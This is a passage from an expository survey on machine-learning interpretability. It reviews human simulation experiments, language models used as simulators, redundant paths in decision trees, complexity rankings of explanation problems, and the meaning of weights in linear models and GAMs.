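Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) made the newest direct comparison, in *Rules or Weights?*. They trained neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six features, then imitated the networks with decision trees two or three questions deep and linear models with three or six weights. Some of the 340 participants used only trees, some only weights, and some a mixture of the two. Participants predicted the network's output, sometimes with the tree or weights in view and sometimes from memory. The trees and linear models matched the network's output on 90% of cases, so a person who followed them perfectly would score 90%.

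On the mushrooms, people who could see the tree were right 78.7% of the time, against 65.6% for people who could see the weights, which agrees with Slack's result. But when the tree was hidden, accuracy fell to 63.9% on both datasets, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. On the wines, people working from memory were right 72.3% of the time if they had learned the weights and 63.9% if they had learned the tree. Trees seem easy to read but hard to remember, so which model is easier to simulate can depend on whether people can see it.

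Surprisingly, the larger trees and linear models were not significantly harder to use than the smaller ones. The way people read the weights may explain this. In a preliminary study, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud as they worked. Some multiplied roughly and left out the small terms. Others looked only at whether each weight was positive or negative and whether the feature's value was high or low. This is much less work than the calculation in Lipton's definition. Signs are easy to remember, which would also explain why people managed without the display. With the trees, the students followed the path from question to question as intended.

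Participants also had to change one feature so that the network's output would flip. On the wines, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees, and on the mushrooms there was no significant difference. These figures are a weaker measure of how well people understood the tree or the weights, because an answer counted as correct only if the network's output flipped. A person could correctly move a wine across a threshold in the tree and still fail if the network's output flipped at a different point.

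### When people say that they understand

Asking people whether they understand a model is quicker than testing them. In *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked 57 people, mostly students in computer science, statistics and business, to rate how easy several models were to understand on a scale from 1 to 5. A PIE model adds up the separate contributions of individual features, then adds a correction from a large set of trees that nobody is expected to follow. People rated a PIE model with six features, in which the correction made up 10% of the prediction, almost as highly as a linear model with seven. They rated it above a linear model with 14 features, even though the linear model had no opaque part.

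The differences in rating were small, and the students never had to predict anything. By Lipton's definition the order should be reversed, because a person can work through 14 multiplications and 14 additions but cannot calculate the opaque correction at all. The students may have been judging how tidy the account of a prediction looked. The opaque part still affected their ratings, which fell when it grew to 40%, and some students called that model vague.

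*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with ratings. Its 200 participants looked at curves with highlighted regions and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to each curve. The researchers varied how much of the highlighting fell on the part of the curve that determined the class. Participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated with their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct.

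Prediction is also an imperfect test of understanding. Some of Baer's participants predicted the classes accurately but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI was using. Unlike the clerk, who follows the correct formula, they believed in a wrong rule. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. The highlighting imitated a post-hoc explanation, so these results are not direct evidence about trees or linear models, but they do apply to forward simulation as a test.

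### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now ask a language model to predict what another model will do. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare post-hoc explanations that describe the concepts inside a text classifier with lists of typical words. The language model read an explanation, usually with some examples of the classifier's outputs, and then predicted the classifier's outputs for new texts. The researchers ran 24,560 variations of the test with GPT-4o-mini for about seven dollars. A smaller set of tests with two versions of Gemini 1.5 ranked the explanation methods in much the same order, and the same method came first with all three language models.

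Poché and colleagues also encountered the shortcut that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns about. When the classifier sorted biographies by profession with the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference, probably because the language model could recognise a surgeon's biography without them. Explanations clearly helped after the researchers changed names like "Surgeon" to "Class_0". A human expert could take the same shortcut, which is why Slack and Lage used invented data.

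The simulator can be very different from a human reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a simulator with the same architecture as the model it has to predict. The researchers train one copy of the simulator with explanations and another without them, and use the difference in their scores to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people.

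If a language model predicts another model's behaviour better with an explanation than without it, and cannot take a shortcut, then the explanation contains usable information about that behaviour. This is worth knowing before paying for a human study, but it does not show that people could use the information. A language model with a calculator could work through a linear model with 5,000 weights, which would take a person days. There is also no reason to assume that eight visible weights would confuse a language model as they confused the people pricing apartments. Poché and colleagues say there is no proof that human participants would rank the explanations in the same order.

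Rawshan and colleagues tried to build human limits into the simulator. Their program can forget a threshold, takes two seconds for each mental calculation and chooses between the strategies the students described. Across twelve combinations of dataset and display, its average accuracy on forward simulation correlated at 0.91 with the participants' accuracy. But the researchers had first adjusted it to each participant's answers, so they have not yet shown that it can predict how new people would do with a new model.

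### The display and the participants

Each score in these experiments depends on how the model was displayed as well as on the model itself. The apartment experiments show this most clearly, because the formula stayed the same while people's success changed with the weights they could see and the warning they received. If people do badly with a worksheet for logistic regression, a better worksheet might help.

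The scores also cover only the people who remained in the analysis. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because so many failed the practice questions. Rawshan and colleagues turned away 300 people who failed their comprehension questions, almost as many as they kept. Accuracy among everyone who tried would presumably have been lower. The models were also small for practical reasons. Slack and colleagues dropped a planned ten-feature dataset after a pilot showed that people were taking too long.

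Most of the researchers also removed or disguised the subject matter, using letters for features, aliens for patients or "Type 1" for poisonous mushrooms. This was a sensible precaution, but a doctor using a decision tree knows what blood pressure is and may notice when a question makes no medical sense. Slack and colleagues' 77% success rate for trees came from online participants using a diagram with features called *a* and *b*. Doctors using a medical tree could do better or worse.

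## Decision trees: readable questions, large trees and redundant paths

The decision trees that people simulated in these experiments were small enough to fit in one diagram. With a larger tree, a person may be able to simulate one prediction but not the whole model, because the size of the tree can grow much faster than the number of steps for one prediction. If every path asks d yes-or-no questions, the tree has 2ᵈ leaves (end points) and 2ᵈ − 1 questions. The table shows how long a person would need at ten seconds per question.

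| Questions on each path | Questions in the tree | Leaves | Time for one prediction | Time to read every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 30 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 6 | 63 | 64 | 1 minute | 10.5 minutes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1,024 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,576 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 364 eight-hour days |

A full tree of depth 20 is therefore interpretable in one sense but not in another. Each question can be as clear as "is the patient over 60?", and a prediction takes 20 comparisons, fewer steps than a linear model with 11 weights. But nobody could hold the tree's million leaves in mind. A reader who follows one path also learns little about the others. If the answer to the first question changes, the case moves to the other half of the tree, which has 524,288 leaves, and the next 19 questions may all be new. In a linear model, each weight gives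 the effect of a change in its input, and that effect is the same for every case.

Trained trees are seldom full, because training does not normally create a leaf that no training case reaches. A tree with a million leaves would therefore need at least a million training cases. Real trees can still be very deep. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) lists one with a depth of 60 and 9,969 nodes, or roughly 5,000 questions and 5,000 leaves. At ten seconds per question, a person could follow any prediction from this tree in ten minutes or less, but would need almost 14 hours to read the whole tree.

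### Paths with unnecessary conditions

Even in a small tree, a single path can mislead. Suppose a lender approves anyone who owns a home or has a steady job. A tree for this rule can split applicants first by home ownership, with all owners approved, and then split the rest by whether they have a steady job. An applicant with a steady job but no home follows the path "no home, steady job, approve". Read as an explanation, this path suggests that not owning a home contributed to the approval, when the job alone was enough.

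Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, give the same example in symbols, with the rule "x₁ or x₂" and the path x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1. They compare the path with a sufficient reason, a set of feature values that fixes the model's output whatever the other features are. Here x₂ = 1 is a sufficient reason by itself, so the condition x₁ = 0 is redundant. They found the same problem in a small tree trained on a teaching dataset about when to play tennis. One path has the conditions "high humidity, overcast", although the tree predicts play on every overcast day, regardless of humidity.

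A redundant path still records the calculation correctly, and a person who follows it gets the right output. But many people mistakenly read its steps as a list of reasons. The statistician Leo Breiman, a pioneer of tree methods, wrote that "On interpretability, trees rate an A+", and Izza and colleagues trace much of that reputation to the assumption that a path is a short explanation.

Which conditions are redundant depends on the order of the questions. If the lender's tree asks about the job first, the same applicant's path is just "steady job, approve", but the path for an applicant with a home and no steady job now contains a redundant condition. The two trees give the same output for every applicant. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) calls such trees predictively equivalent and points out that most training programs return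 one of them arbitrarily. The choice affects which features look important and how the tree handles missing values. If nobody knows whether the applicant owns a home, the tree that asks about the home first can't get past that question, while the tree that asks about the job first can still approve anyone with a steady job.

To remove the ambiguity, McTavish and colleagues convert a tree into a logical formula that is the same for all equivalent trees. Marques-Silva (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, replied that the conversion takes exponential time and memory on some trees. He also showed that using it to test whether two trees are equivalent can give the wrong answer unless two constraints hold, one of which may be hard to guarantee.

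For some rules, no order of questions avoids redundancy. Izza and colleagues prove this for "x₁ or x₂ or … or xₘ". In any tree that is right on every input, the path on which every answer is 0 must ask about all m features before predicting "no", because the last one might still be 1. If the last answer is 1, the path contains m − 1 zeros and a single 1, and that 1 is a sufficient reason by itself. With 20 features, 19 of the 20 conditions on this path are redundant. Better training would not help, since the argument applies to every correct tree. The redundancy isn't caused by size either, because the smallest such tree has only 20 questions and 21 leaves.

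Other rules cause no redundancy. A tree for "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1" must test both variables on every path. Izza and colleagues show that a tree is free of redundancy only if removing any condition from any of its paths, written as a rule, would make that rule incorrect. They argue that few functions allow such a tree, so trees trained on real data should rarely be free of redundancy.

### How common redundant paths are

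To test this, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs. One came from the company Interpretable AI (IAI), which aims to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of six. The other, ITI, built deeper trees on average. A path counted as redundant if it contained at least one unnecessary feature.

| | IAI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant paths, average over the trees | 32.1% | 46.9% |
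| Possible inputs that follow a redundant path, average | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Possible inputs that follow a redundant path, worst tree | 89% | 98% |

Redundancy varied widely between datasets. In the IAI tree that rates cars, 86% of the 22 paths were redundant, and on average 45% of the features in those paths were unnecessary. In the tree that recognises handwritten digits, none of the 61 paths was redundant. The figures for possible inputs weight every combination of feature values equally, including those that never occur, so they do not measure how many real applicants or patients would follow a redundant path.

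The researchers also checked 24 trees that other authors had published as examples in textbooks, surveys and papers. All 24 had at least one redundant path, although 19 were no more than three questions deep. In a tree from a medical application, 13 of the 20 paths were redundant.

Redundant paths occur even in optimal sparse trees, which programs such as OSDT and GOSDT find by balancing accuracy against the number of leaves. Izza and colleagues examined four published trees from these programs, and between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One path tested five features when two of them determined the prediction. Fewer leaves make a tree easier to contemplate, but the remaining paths can still contain conditions that don't affect the prediction.

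The longest paths shrink the most. In a tree of depth 48 trained on thyroid data, one path contains 40 questions, but five or six features are enough to determine its prediction. Part of this gap arises because ITI often tests the same feature several times along a path, each time with a different threshold.

### Removing the redundant conditions

Izza and colleagues leave the tree as it is and shorten the explanation. Their program starts with the conditions on a path, drops one feature at a time, and checks whether the remaining conditions still rule out every path to a different prediction. If they do not, it restores the feature.

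Their 2020 paper has an example that a person can check by hand. The rule is "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)", and the input 1, 0, 1, 1 follows a path with four conditions to the prediction "yes": x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1. Four other paths in the tree lead to "no".

| Path to "no" | Conditions that rule it out |
|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 0 | x₁ = 1, x₃ = 1 |
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | x₁ = 1, x₄ = 1 |
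| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 | x₃ = 1 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | x₄ = 1 |

Only x₃ = 1 rules out the third path, and only x₄ = 1 rules out the fourth, so the explanation needs both conditions. Together they also rule out the first two paths, so the program can drop x₁ and x₂ and shorten the explanation to x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1.

Removing the redundancy from a whole tree took an average of 0.06 seconds for IAI and 0.29 seconds for ITI. By comparison, training an IAI tree took 70 seconds.

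The result may be one of many. For a ten-question path in another of their trees, Izza and colleagues found 39 sets of two to four features, each sufficient and impossible to shorten. A person who sees one of these sets learns why the prediction holds, but may be wrong about how to change it. If they change the features in that set, one of the other 38 may still guarantee the same prediction. Another problem, raised in *ReasonX* (2026), is that sufficient reasons are defined only for fully specified cases. If an applicant's income is unknown, different incomes may lead to different predictions, leaving no single prediction to explain.

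The shortened explanation is post-hoc but reliable, because the program checks it against every path that could contradict it. But a tree that needs this program is hardly understandable on its own. In the lender's tree, a person can see without the program that a job is always enough, just by looking at both questions. In a tree with thousands of leaves, they would have to check every path to a different prediction to see the same thing. The size of the whole tree therefore matters even for understanding a single prediction.

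Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. A defender of trees can reject that condition. Someone who only wants to verify a calculation, like the defence attorney checking a client's risk score, needs the path itself and can follow a redundant one as easily as any other.

### Ranking models by how hard they are to question

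Sufficient reasons also feature in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020), which examines whether common claims such as "linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks" have a formal counterpart. The paper proposes ranking families of models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their predictions. One family counts as more interpretable than another on a given question if the question falls into a strictly easier complexity class for the first.

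They introduce the main questions with an imaginary journal that uses a program to accept or reject papers:

- What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? An author might need to improve the motivation and delete two formulas.
- What is the smallest sufficient reason for the decision? The program might reject any paper of more than ten pages in small type, whatever else is in it.
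- How many of the possible inputs with certain features get a positive answer? The program might accept only one in 20 of the papers that cite nothing from the journal.

They also study a simpler version of the second question, which is whether a proposed set of features is a sufficient reason. To simplify the mathematics, they restrict all features and outputs to yes-or-no values.

A complexity class groups problems by how the work grows with the size of the input, which here includes the model. A problem is easy, in this technical sense, if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. Four harder classes matter here:

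- For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case. A quick method for one such problem would solve all of them, and most researchers believe that none exists.
- For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can check a counterexample quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to make sure that there is none.
- For a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem (read "sigma-two-p"), even checking a proposed solution can be as hard as a coNP-complete problem.
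- A #P-complete problem (read "sharp-P") asks for the number of solutions. Researchers believe that these problems are harder than all the others.

The table shows what Barceló and colleagues proved. A linear classifier here is a weighted sum that answers "yes" when it reaches a threshold.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the output | easy | easy | NP-complete |
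| Whether a given set is a sufficient reason | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of inputs with a positive answer | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Trees do better than networks on every question. Linear classifiers do better than networks on the first three and fall into the same complexity class on the fourth. Neither trees nor linear classifiers are better overall, because finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard for trees and counting is hard for linear classifiers.

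The results in the first column are strictly about free binary decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can rejoin. Every tree is such a diagram, so any problem that is easy for the diagrams is also easy for trees. A problem that is hard for the diagrams could still be easy for trees, but Barceló and colleagues prove the NP-completeness result with ordinary trees, so it applies to them too.

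Their proof starts from a known NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether k points in a network of one-way links with no loops can be chosen so that every other point has a link from a chosen one. They turn the network into a tree with one feature per point. Its main path tests whether each feature is 1 and ends in "yes". If a feature is 0, the tree leaves the main path and predicts "yes" only if at least one of the points that link to that feature's point has the value 1. For the input whose features are all 1, a set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when the corresponding points solve the network problem. A quick method for trees would therefore solve the network problem quickly too. Two later papers, *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), also state the result for decision trees themselves.

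The fast program for removing redundancy finds a reason that cannot lose a condition, but a smaller reason may exist. Take the rule "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)" and a tree that tests x₂ and x₃ first. If all three features are 1, the path is x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1. Neither condition is redundant, because dropping either one would allow a "no". Yet x₁ = 1 is a sufficient reason on its own, and x₁ is not on the path. Finding the smallest reason can require searching through combinations of features from all over the tree.

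### Why the two simple families differ

A linear classifier needs no such search. Suppose that it outputs "yes" when 5a + 3b + 2c + d is at least 8, and that all four features of an input are 1. At worst, a feature left free becomes 0, which removes its weight from the sum. A program can therefore fix the features with the largest weights first. Fixing only a guarantees a sum of 5, which is too low. Fixing a and b guarantees 8, so these two features are the smallest sufficient reason.

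Counting the inputs that receive a "yes" is easier for a decision tree than for a linear classifier, because each input ends at exactly one leaf and the counts for the "yes" leaves can be added. In a tree for "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" that asks the questions in order, the first "yes" leaf covers four of the eight possible inputs, the second covers two and the third covers one, for a total of seven. The linear classifier has no leaves whose counts can be added. Checking all 16 inputs of the example shows that five reach the threshold of 8, but with 50 features there are more than a quadrillion inputs to check.

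Counting is easier for many linear classifiers than the label "#P-complete" implies. Barceló and colleagues show that it is easy when the weights are small whole numbers, because a program can track how many combinations give each total. With 50 features and weights from 1 to 10, there are at most 501 totals, and the count takes about 25,000 additions. For other weights, a program can approximate the count to any desired accuracy in reasonable time. Neither method is known to work for neural networks in general, so the table understates the advantage of linear classifiers over networks.

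Finding the shortest reason for a tree's prediction is hard, but a reason from which no feature can be dropped is easy to find and often good enough. Such reasons can still be long, so researchers have studied reasons that fix the prediction for, say, 95% of the values the other features could take. Surprisingly, this looser requirement makes the problem harder. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that no quick method can find even a reason of this looser kind from which no feature can be dropped in every tree, unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* shows that the size of the smallest reason of this kind is hard even to approximate. Finding these looser reasons is easy for some restricted trees, including monotone ones, where raising a feature's value can only push the output in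 one direction.

### Ensembles, additive models and realistic inputs

Combining even a few simple models can make their predictions computationally hard to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles whose members vote on the prediction. With only two linear classifiers, it is already hard to check a proposed sufficient reason or to find the smallest input change that alters the prediction. The proof uses one classifier to test whether a selection of numbers adds up to at least a target and the other to test whether it adds up to at most that target. Both tests pass only if the sum equals the target, and deciding whether such a selection exists is NP-complete.

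Most of these questions are much easier to answer for ensembles with a small, fixed number of trees. The work grows roughly as mᵏ, where k is the number of trees and m is the number of leaves in each. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, which a computer can handle easily, but 100 such trees give 10²⁰⁰. Using smaller trees does not remove the difficulty if their number can grow. By this measure, a forest of hundreds of trees does not deserve the "highly interpretable" rating in Google's glossary, even though most questions about each individual tree are easy to answer. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is hard even for a single tree.

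For generalized additive models, the difficulty of finding the smallest sufficient reason depends on how a program represents the curves and on what values the features can take. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that it is easy if the curves are splines, which are made of simple polynomial pieces. If each curve is a neural network or a set of boosted trees and the features are continuous, it is hard, because a program has to find the highest and lowest points of every curve. The difference disappears if each feature has a short list of possible values, since the program can try them all. The type of curve should matter little to a person looking at a plot, who can usually see the highest and lowest points.

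Counting positive answers is #P-complete for all the additive classifiers studied. Deciding whether a feature is redundant, meaning that it never changes the answer, is coNP-complete for additive classifiers with discrete features. For example, a model that answers "yes" when 10a + 10b + c is at least 10 has a weight for c, but c never changes the answer when a, b and c are each 0 or 1. Shapley values are easy to compute for a spline model that predicts a number, but computing them is #P-complete once a threshold turns that number into "yes" or "no".

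All these results let the free features take any combination of values, even unrealistic ones. A sufficient reason for a medical prediction may therefore need an extra condition only to rule out a pregnant man. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) considers explanations that have to hold only for realistic inputs. Restricting the inputs can shorten a sufficient reason and never makes it longer, but it requires a way to identify realistic inputs. If a neural network identifies them, the questions about trees and linear classifiers become as hard as the same questions about networks. If another tree identifies them, trees keep their computational advantage. Linear classifiers lose part of theirs even if the model identifying realistic inputs is also linear, because finding the smallest change that alters a prediction becomes NP-complete.

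### Worst cases and small models

Complexity results describe how the worst-case work grows as models get larger, so they are of little use for judging a particular small model. A tree with ten yes-or-no features has only 1,024 sets of features that could be the smallest sufficient reason, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. Even a network can be easy to question if it is small enough. The network with five inputs and three hidden units takes 39 steps per prediction. If its inputs are yes-or-no features, a person could work through all 32 possible cases in 1,248 steps, or about three and a half hours at ten seconds per step. The person could then use the list of results to answer every question in the table, even though all of those questions are hard for networks in general.

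Large models have the opposite problem. Counting the positive answers of a full tree of depth 20 is "easy" because a program visits each leaf only once, but there are more than a million leaves. The technical definition measures work relative to the size of the model, so it does not cover Lipton's complaint that the model itself is too big.

Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case analysis is a limitation and suggest looking for properties of models that better predict the difficulty in practice. They also note that their ranking depends on which questions one chooses to ask. They do not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability, since most definitions refer to people and are partly subjective. They present their work as a test of whether a formal measure matches common beliefs about models. On most of the questions, it matches the belief that trees and linear models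 are more interpretable than networks.

Their questions are also post-hoc by their own description, so the ranking shows how efficiently a computer can explain a trained model, not whether a person can understand it without help. Bassan, Amir and colleagues make the same distinction. They recommend building ensembles from a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones, because this keeps most questions manageable for a computer. That could be bad advice for a person who wants to take in the whole model, because three full trees of depth 20 have 3,145,728 leaves, while thirty trees of depth three have 240.

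## Decomposability: whether each part has a meaning

Decomposability, Lipton's second sense of transparency, requires every input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning, however many there are. A decision tree with a million leaves can be decomposable if each of its questions has a meaning, even though nobody can take in the whole tree. Molnar and colleagues similarly argue that to analyse a model by its components, a person must be able to interpret each one but need not understand the whole model.

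Lipton connects decomposability with "intelligibility", a term he takes from research on generalized additive models. In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) want users to understand what each feature contributes to a prediction. This is a weaker requirement than Lipton's, because a person can know a feature's contribution without knowing what every number behind it means.

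### Reading a GAM one curve at a time

One of their GAMs predicts the strength of concrete from eight features, using 1,030 samples. The curve for cement is nearly a straight line, while the curves for water and age bend in complicated ways. A linear model would misleadingly give water a single slope. Because a GAM adds the features' contributions, each plot shows its feature's entire effect on the prediction.

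In the most accurate GAMs that Lou and colleagues trained, each round of training fits 100 tiny trees to one feature and adds their average to that feature's curve. After 500 rounds, a single curve would combine 50,000 trees, and nobody could say what each threshold in them means. Such a GAM is decomposable only if the curve counts as the part, rather than the numbers that produced it. This seems fair, because all the trees for a curve use the same feature, so one plot can show their sum in full.

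In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used models of this kind on hospital data. Their model of the risk of dying from pneumonia has 56 terms, 46 for single features and ten for pairs of features. The age curve is flat and low up to about 50, climbs quickly from 66 and levels off in the late eighties. A doctor can check this curve against experience without looking at the other 55 terms. The asthma term again lowers the predicted risk, and a doctor who spots this can delete or redraw the term.

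A second model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. It has 4,456 terms, so working out one prediction by hand takes 4,456 readings from plots and as many additions, or about 25 hours at ten seconds per step. But each curve is still as easy to read as those in the first model. For one patient with a predicted probability of 93%, the largest contributions came from frequent hospital stays, including 19 in the past year.

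The researchers showed only the six largest terms for each patient, and they estimate that usually fewer than 100 matter for any one person. They call the model "surprisingly intelligible". Three years earlier, Lou, Caruana and Gehrke had written that even linear models become less intelligible with hundreds of terms. By Lipton's definition, the later judgment is right, because adding parts does not make a model less decomposable. But a doctor who spent one minute on each curve would need 74 hours to check them all.

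### Inputs a person can understand

If a model adds 0.4 to its prediction for each unit of a feature called x12, the weight doesn't explain the prediction unless we know what x12 is. Lipton's definition therefore rules out some models with anonymous or highly engineered features, even if their formulas are simple.

A feature needs more than a readable name to be interpretable. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found that only 30 gave any definition. They propose a list of separate properties and illustrate most of them with a model that predicts a car's top speed.

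| Property of a feature | What it requires | A feature that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The user knows the words or codes | x12 |
| Human-worded | The wording is natural for the user | "Colour is blue: true" |
| Understandable | It is a real-world quantity the user can reason about | Normalized horsepower |
| Meaningful | The user has reason to expect a link with the target | Colour |
| Trackable | The user can trace the value to the raw data | A quality score built from other features |
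| Simulatable | The user can recompute the value from the raw data | "Yearly miles travelled", which might be a total or an average |

The list grew out of projects such as a lasso model that helps social workers decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. People had chosen its more than 400 features by hand and described them in plain English, but most of the users' confusion and distrust still came from the features. Some had awkward wording, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Another feature lowered the risk score when both parents' dates of birth were missing, and one expert could not imagine how missing dates could be protective.

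The feature for missing dates of birth satisfies decomposability on the input side, because everyone understood what it recorded. They did not understand why the model gave it that weight. Lipton's requirement therefore corresponds to Zytek's "readable" and "understandable". A feature that is not "meaningful" in Zytek's sense can still meet this requirement, but it is a reason to question the model.

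A feature's values need a clear meaning, as does its name. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate recorded as 0, which the hospitals used as a code for "not measured or assumed normal". No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A reader who doesn't know about the code would misunderstand the left end of the heart-rate curve.

Some feature engineering does little harm because a person can undo it. Suppose a model gives a weight of 20 km/h to normalized horsepower, (h − 150)/50, where h is horsepower and 150 is its average. Since 20 × (h − 150)/50 = 0.4h − 60, the model adds 0.4 km/h per unit of horsepower. Zytek and colleagues recommend reversing such steps before showing a model to its users. The logarithm of humidity is harder to reason about, but its weight still defines a curve that a reader can plot against ordinary humidity. If a feature combines several measurements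 nonlinearly, though, it may be impossible to give each measurement its own contribution.

### Three readings of a weight

The apartment model from the experiments on visible weights adds $350,000 for each bathroom. A person could take this number to mean any of the following:

- **Its role in the computation:** if the number of bathrooms in the input goes up by one and the floor area stays the same, the predicted price rises by $350,000.
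- **The association with the target:** in the data, apartments with an extra bathroom and the same floor area sold for $350,000 more on average.
- **The effect of a change in the world:** an owner who installs another bathroom can sell the apartment for $350,000 more.

The model's formula establishes only a weight's role in the computation, which would be true even if someone had made the weights up. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes this role as purely a property of the prediction rule. According to *Discussion* (2014), a comment on a statistical test for the lasso, many other textbooks wrongly define a weight as the change in the outcome rather than the change in the predicted outcome.

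Weights still need careful interpretation. In logistic regression, raising a feature by one always changes the sum inside the logistic function by that feature's weight, but the change in probability depends on the starting probability. Adding one to the sum raises a probability of 5% to 13%, and one of 50% to 73%. If a model has both age and age squared as features, one can't be raised while the other stays fixed, so neither weight alone describes a change that could happen.

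Lipton's own example of decomposability, in which weights represent strengths of association between features and label, uses the second reading. Whether weights do represent this depends on how they were set. With a single feature and ordinary least squares, the weight is the slope of the best-fitting line through the data. With several features, each weight depends on which other features are in the model, and correlation among them can even reverse its sign. Someone can also change a weight after training. In the 1990s, a logistic regression for pneumonia learned a negative weight for asthma, and Caruana and colleagues point out that this was easy to correct by setting the weight to zero or a positive number. The corrected weight would still describe the computation exactly, but it would deliberately contradict the association in the data.

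The curves of a GAM have the same limits. Two methods of fitting the concrete data give different slopes in places for coarse and fine aggregate (gravel and sand). Each curve accurately describes its own model, but where the curves differ, they cannot both be right about concrete. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves are not causal and that some would change if they added or removed features and retrained the model.

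The third reading requires knowledge that is not in the model. Molnar and colleagues give the example of wet ground, which helps predict tomorrow's weather because it carries information about today's, though hosing down the pavement would not bring rain. *Comment on "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures"* (2021), a reply to Breiman's essay, adds that people can mistakenly read causes into any predictive model, simple or complex.

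Careful choice of features may make one weight a causal effect, but it seldom makes every weight one. Suppose that smoking directly adds 2 points to a person's risk of stroke. It also raises blood pressure by 10 units, each of which adds another 0.5 points, so the total effect of smoking is 7 points. A linear model with both features can recover the 0.5 for blood pressure, but it gives smoking a weight of 2, because that weight is the difference in risk between smokers and non-smokers with the same blood pressure. *Generalised linear models for prognosis and intervention* (2019) states that estimating the effect of a different cause usually requires a different model. Epidemiologists call the mistake of reading several weights in one model as total effects the "Table 2 fallacy".

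The missing guarantee matters more for some uses than for others. Someone checking whether a lender's formula penalises applicants for their postcode only needs to know how the formula uses the weight. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how changing the treatment would affect the patient, and *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) warns that using ordinary prediction models for such decisions could seriously harm patients.

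### Adding unlike quantities

Decomposability also requires the calculations to have a meaning, and some critics deny that a weighted sum has one. In *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023) give the example of a doctor trying to interpret 5 × blood pressure + 3 × body temperature + 7 × body mass index. They argue that the total has no physical meaning because the three features measure different things, so an explanation based on it is only a "quasi-explanation". They prefer decision trees and rules, which can compare each feature with a threshold in its own units.

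They also describe a rule that diagnoses cancer if

0.3 × (tumour size in mm²) + 0.4 × (shape measure) + 0.5 × (% growth) > 10

Here size appears to matter less than growth, because its weight is 0.3 and growth's is 0.5. If the doctor measures size in square centimetres instead, its weight becomes 30, and size appears to matter far more than growth.

However, a weight has units too. In the car formula, 4.6 is in miles per gallon per thousand pounds, so multiplying it by a car's weight gives miles per gallon, and the formula subtracts the result from another number of miles per gallon. The tumour rule works the same way. A tumour of 20 mm² contributes 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. Measuring it in square centimetres changes the weight to 30, but the contribution is still 30 × 0.2 = 6 points. Huber and colleagues are right that comparing raw weights is a poor way to judge importance, but their example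 does not show that the sum is meaningless.

The strength of this reply depends on how meaningful the common unit is. Miles per gallon need no explanation. In the hospital models, every term is in log odds, which the model adds up and converts into a probability. One extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, which a doctor can learn to interpret. In the tumour rule, a point has no meaning except as a tenth of what a diagnosis requires, and doubling all the weights and the threshold would leave every diagnosis unchanged. A doctor can compare the parts of this sum with one another, but can interpret six points of cancer evidence only as six tenths of what a diagnosis requires.

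### One function, different parts

So far, each model's parts have been fixed, but when features interact, a model can be divided into parts in more than one way. Suppose a risk score adds one point for patients who take both drug A and drug B. If x₁ and x₂ indicate whether a patient takes A and B (1 for yes, 0 for no), the score is x₁x₂. It has no separate term for either drug, so a reader would conclude that the drugs raise risk only in combination.

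Another analyst might code the same facts as +1 for taking a drug and −1 for not taking it. Then x = (1 + u)/2, and the same score becomes

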